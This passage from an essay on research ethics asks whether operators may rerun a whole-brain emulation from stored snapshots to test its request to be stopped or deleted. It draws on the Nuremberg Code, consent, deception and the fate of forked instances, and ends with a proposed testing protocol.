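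The case for the narrow reading is that nobody had asked for anything at 4:52. If the restored instance is a different person from the original, the original has no more authority over it than one twin has over the other's medical treatment. Philosophers haven't settled whether it is a different person. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or another instantiation of the same one.

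But a new person who never asked to stop was still started without having asked for it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that tests and alters an emulation called Emma over millions of subjective years, to make her safe and useful enough to sell. The first wrong they list is creating her, because the company does so for its own purposes and can foresee harms that won't be mainly for her benefit. They accept that causing suffering can be justified if it prevents something worse, as in much of medicine, but most of Emma's suffering is avoidable.

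A few reruns are far milder than what happens to Emma, and the operators may be trying to help the emulation that asked. But the help goes to the original, while the rerun bears the burden. Bradley and Saad point out that a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a stranger a generous present. So if the rerun is a new person, the operators are using one person for the benefit of another. If it is the same person, that person may already have asked them not to do this. Neither view gives the operators permission, though if the rerun is a new person, they could still argue that the benefit is large enough.

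The operators can follow the wider reading as long as they are unsure, because a stored snapshot presumably experiences nothing. They shouldn't delete the snapshots on a guess, since they couldn't undo that.

### The right to leave an experiment

In their 1947 judgment on Nazi doctors, the judges at Nuremberg set out ten rules for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The ninth rule allows subjects to end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, is broader and requires researchers to tell participants that they can withdraw at any time without reprisal.

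Suppose the request recurs in nine of ten reruns. Each rerun is a new subject, so nine of the ten subjects have withdrawn. In an ordinary study, that would be a reason to stop the study. Here it is the result the operators were looking for, even though it consists entirely of requests like the one they doubted when the original made it.

The operators can avoid part of the difficulty by treating leaving the test and being deleted as separate decisions. A participant can leave a drug trial without showing that the decision was well considered. Similarly, the operators can pause an instance on request alone, as they did with the original, without deciding whether it really wants to be deleted. They can't keep a rerun going on the grounds that its request might be a glitch.

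An instance that withdraws goes into storage, unlike a trial participant, who can go home. The tenth rule of the Nuremberg Code also requires the scientist in charge to be ready to stop an experiment on finding probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure the subject. Operators who expect nine in ten instances to ask to stop have some cause for concern before they begin.

### Pausing at the first request

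Pausing each instance as soon as it asks to stop takes very little away from the test, because the rerun already counts as a recurrence of the request. If nine of ten instances ask halfway through a 15-minute window and the tenth never does, the ten reruns take about 1.4 subject-hours instead of 2.5. However, the operators lose the chance to hear the instance's reasons or see whether it changes its mind. They could first ask "Can we talk about this for a few minutes?" and pause the instance if it says no.

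If the emulation runs faster than a biological brain, software will have to pause it. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, an operator who took ten seconds to react would leave the instance waiting for nearly three hours of its own time. A program that detects a stop phrase could react at once, though it might miss a request worded unusually. It also wouldn't help an instance that suffers without asking for anything.

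### What happens to the forks

After the test, ten paused instances remain. In the Live Science interview, Sandberg said death is bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience and identity. He thinks an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its latest memories could have a "partial death" that seems less bad. A fork that ran for 15 minutes would lose 15 minutes of memory, roughly what a patient might lose under a sedative.

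Bradley and Saad are much more concerned. They allow that a person might survive memory erasure, or even division into two. But the company routinely deletes entire copies of Emma, and they think nothing of those people survives. Shulman and Bostrom add a reason to worry about very short runs. A new copy has an adult mind and could live for a very long time, so if dying young is a serious loss, deleting the copy after a few minutes deprives it of nearly all the life it could have had.

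Partial death also requires that something survives. If the operators delete the forks and then, because of what the forks said, delete the original and its snapshots, they have nothing left to restore. They should therefore keep every fork at least until they have decided about the original. The instance that never asked to stop is the hardest case, because it may have wanted to continue, while the other nine wanted an end of some kind.

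Keeping forks is affordable, since thirteen of them would fill about 1.6 petabytes at one byte per synapse. But Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, because saving and restoring more copies replaces wrongful destruction with wrongful creation. They also ask what would stop someone from eventually deleting the backups.

If deleting a fork counts as killing it, a plan to delete all the forks may break the fifth rule of the Nuremberg Code, which forbids experiments that researchers have prior reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury. The rule makes an exception, perhaps, for experiments in which the doctors are also subjects. Durham, who ran copies of himself in *Permutation City*, might have claimed that exception, even though his copies died rather than him.

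### Consent before the scan

The laboratory could settle many of these questions with the person before the scan. For example, she might allow up to 13 reruns of half an hour each, from snapshots no more than four hours old, with new random seeds and gentler surroundings but no added pain. The consent form should also state who can order a test, who can stop it, and whether the operators will store, resume or delete the forks.

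A general agreement to let the laboratory keep her data wouldn't be enough to permit reruns of her snapshot. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), a rewritten paragraph of the declaration calls for consent to the storage and foreseeable secondary use of identifiable data. A snapshot is highly identifiable, and running it again is a foreseeable secondary use.

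The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* shows what detailed terms might look like. LoadBear is an emulation who lets strangers run copies of his mind on certain conditions. They may not torture him, they must let him contact an outside party such as the government of Canada, and they need his consent to roll him back to an earlier state. If they no longer want him, they should pause him and store his current state, or find someone who will. He expects people to comply partly because a copy won't cooperate with anyone who breaks the terms. The threat of losing his cooperation might protect a copy used as a worker, but it wouldn't deter operators who only want to see whether he asks to stop.

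Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could validly consent to her treatment. She can't agree to the process that creates her before she exists. This is less of a problem for an emulation of one person, because the original could agree beforehand and the emulation would remember doing so, whereas Emma's makers combine scans of thousands of volunteers. Bradley and Saad's other doubts apply to both kinds of emulation. Consent has to be informed, and nobody yet knows what it is like to be an emulation. They also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure harms someone mainly for other people's benefit, as when a person gives a kidney to a stranger. Finally, they point out that someone whose mind has changed drastically may no longer consent, and a fault could change an emulation that much within hours.

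Some experiments may also be wrong even with consent. Live Science describes as an open question whether an emulation could rightly volunteer for very painful or lethal experiments, knowing that a backup would replace it. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, although Sandberg notes that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before.

### Instances that object to what they signed

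Sandberg also asks whether a contract still applies to both copies after someone copies one of the parties. For reruns, the question is whether the form can bind an instance that objects. The person might have wanted it to. Before the scan, she could have reasoned that a fault might make her ask for deletion when she would rather live, and told the operators to test any such request even if she protested. Some psychiatric patients similarly agree in advance to be treated in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. But a rerun may not benefit from the test, whereas the patient who refuses treatment is the one it is meant to help.

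Chomanski contrasts emulations with airline passengers, who also depend on others for their survival but chose to board. An instance of a person who signed the consent form is somewhat like a passenger, because it remembers signing. But passengers have to stay until the plane lands, while the operators can stop an instance at any moment. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the form as permission to start a rerun, but not to continue it once the instance objects.

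Conflicts are harder to resolve when an emulation refuses reruns that the original person agreed to. Suppose she signed a consent form, and her emulation later says, "Stop, and don't run me again." LoadBear accepts consent only from a competent mind. Even if operators apply the same standard to a withdrawal of consent, they can't assume that the emulation is incompetent, because the reruns are meant to test its competence. Separate evidence of a fault, such as a failed memory test, would give them some reason to follow the form. Without it, the later wish should probably prevail, and they can leave everything in storage while they look for other evidence.

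Operators could also manufacture consent by rerunning the emulation from a snapshot until some instance agreed to be tested. Only the person before the scan or the original emulation should be able to consent.

### Whether to tell an instance what it is

Under the first rule of the Nuremberg Code, a subject should know the nature, duration and purpose of an experiment. A rerun from the 4:52 snapshot knows none of these. It thinks it is the original on an ordinary afternoon, and the operators can preserve this mistake just by saying nothing. If it asks for today's date, they have to refuse to answer, lie or reveal the test.

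Telling a rerun the truth about its situation would change the test. An instance that hears "you are a rerun, and the original asked us to delete it" has been given the idea of stopping and knows that its answer may decide what happens to someone else. It might ask to stop out of fear, or hold back out of loyalty. Either way, the operators would no longer be measuring how often instances ask to stop without prompting.

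Emma's makers face the same problem. They want to know how she will behave after her release, so they trick her into thinking they have already released her. Bradley and Saad consider this a serious wrong because the deception is so extensive and isn't mainly for her benefit. They add that we already condemn much smaller lies, such as inventing a military record for personal gain. Staying silent for 15 minutes is far less serious, but the operators would be doing it for a similar reason.

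A partial solution is to borrow from placebo trials, whose participants agree beforehand not to know whether they are getting the drug. On the emulation's first morning, the operators could tell it that any part of its life might be a rerun and ask it to agree not to be told which. Every later snapshot would include this knowledge, so the original and the reruns would be equally informed. If either asked, the operators could truthfully reply that they had agreed not to say. If the emulation refused these terms, the operators would have to leave it untested or tell it when it was being tested.

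Even an emulation that accepts the terms may behave differently because of them. If 13 half-hour reruns followed every stop request, 13 of the 14 instances that lived through the half hour before a request would be reruns. An instance that worked this out might decide that asking to stop would probably only end a test, and so ask more readily. It might also find the arrangement frightening enough to want to stop.

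The operators could instead explain everything at the end of each rerun and ask the instance whether they may use the result. Psychologists often do this after misleading their volunteers. But the explanation would probably be more distressing for the instance, which would learn that it is a copy about to be stored, than for a volunteer who learns that the other participant was an actor.

### Replacement, reduction and refinement

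In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch set out three principles for limiting harm to research animals. Researchers should replace animals where another method will do, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures so that each animal suffers less. Computer simulations are one hoped-for replacement, but Sandberg (2015) warned in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* that an experiment too painful for an animal may also be too painful for a perfect copy of it.

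For reruns, a sequential test is a form of reduction, and pausing at the first request is a form of refinement. Refinement can conflict with reduction. Virtual painkillers would make a rerun gentler, but they might also remove the cause of the request, in which case the operators would need further reruns without them. Replacement avoids this problem. The second rule of the Nuremberg Code is another reason for replacement, since under it an experiment should yield results that no other method can provide.

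The operators can start with the day's recordings and the 64 snapshots, which they can study without running anything. Comparing successive snapshots might show that activity in the pain system had jumped by two o'clock, or that a block of connection strengths had changed in a way the model's learning rules can't produce. If they found damage like that, they could work on a repair without knowing the recurrence rate. However, snapshots 7.5 minutes apart could miss a disturbance that came and went between them. The records also cover only what happened once, so the operators can't tell from them whether the emulation would have asked to stop anyway.

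The operators could also run one circuit by itself. They could copy the pain pathway from the 4:52 snapshot, feed it the signals it received that afternoon if they had recorded them, and compare its output with that of a healthy circuit. This would miss faults that depend on how regions interact.

It is also unclear how large a circuit can be before it might feel something. Bradley and Saad mention researchers who argue that brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, may soon be candidates for sentience. They also cite a 2024 simulation of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, whose makers remarked in passing that virtual interventions have no limits. Intervening without limits is probably harmless in their model, but it would be a bad rule for larger ones.

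### Watching for signs of suffering

If the operators run the whole emulation, they could watch for functional markers of suffering, patterns of activity that accompany suffering in people, and pause the instance when these appear. Bradley and Saad consider this as a way to protect Emma.

A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers gives some reason to trust such markers in a computer. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that her behaviour and reports never change. If her experience were very different by the end, then at some stage switching a small part of her brain between neurons and chips would noticeably change what she experienced, perhaps making a red apple look green. Yet she would insist that nothing had happened. That is hard to believe, so the finished copy probably has much the same experiences as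 she did.

The argument works only for a copy that functions like a healthy brain, so the markers are least trustworthy for a faulty emulation, which is where the operators most need them. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, who spends much of her training in states outside the normal human range. They also worry that her makers have an incentive to remove the appearance of suffering without removing the suffering. Signs of pain can mislead even in people, since those with pain asymbolia recognise pain but aren't bothered by it.

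Monitoring still requires an instance, though perhaps a very brief one. If a second of activity were enough to detect the markers, the operators could run each of the 64 snapshots for one second and see when suffering seemed to begin. This would take just over a minute of subject time. It would also create 64 instances, and if each is a person, the operators would then be deleting 64 people.

The operators could avoid creating new instances by resuming the original with a painkiller or a friend's company and asking again whether it wants to stop. The same emulation would then take the risk and might benefit. But this keeps someone running after they asked to stop, and because the original remembers its earlier request, its answer wouldn't show how often the request arises without that memory. The operators may not need to know that frequency to decide what to do for this emulation.

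### A protocol for testing a request

A test that respected these limits might go in this order:

1. The operators pause the original when it asks, first checking, if it can bear the question, whether it objects to reruns. They lock the snapshots so that nobody can run one unrecorded.
2. They study the recordings and snapshots, test isolated circuits, and consider whether to resume the original with help.
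3. If they still want reruns, they write down which results would change their decision, and how.
4. They fix the snapshot, the conditions, the greatest number and length of reruns, and what will happen to the forks. They check all of this against the person's consent.
5. They run one instance at a time and pause it when it asks to stop, shows signs of severe distress or reaches the time limit.
6. They stop when the results meet the decision rule or the reruns reach the maximum, store the forks, report every run, and do what they said they would do. If the result is unclear, they keep the original paused and don't extend the test.

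Somebody outside the laboratory should be able to halt the test at any step. Chomanski uses a definition on which people are extremely vulnerable if they can get something they need from only one source, which is free to withhold it. An emulation that only its operators can pause fits this description, and it would be less vulnerable if an independent monitor could also pause it. Research ethics committees have a comparable power to suspend ongoing research, which the American Medical Association lists among the points of the revised declaration. Bradley and Saad think Emma may need a welfare officer to represent her within the company, but they consider this far from sufficient.

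The third step will rule out many tests, because reruns aren't justified if they couldn't change the decision. Suppose the operators would delete the emulation only if they were at least 90 percent sure that it had a considered wish to stop. With the invented probabilities used earlier, reruns can't distinguish a considered wish from a lasting fault, so a considered wish can't become more than 50 percent likely, however many of the ten reruns ask to stop. If the operators are deciding only whether to delete the emulation, the reruns can't change their decision.

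The reruns might affect a different decision, which is whether to resume the original without repairs. Suppose the operators would do so if they were 90 percent sure that the request came from a passing disturbance. With the same probabilities, they would be that sure if four or fewer of ten reruns produced a request, which has about a 19 percent chance of happening. If they also allow a 5 percent chance of a close decision, they need two or fewer requests, which has about a 13 percent chance. So they would most likely put ten instances through the test and then do what they would have done anyway. They would also have to explain why they couldn't just resume the original and ask.
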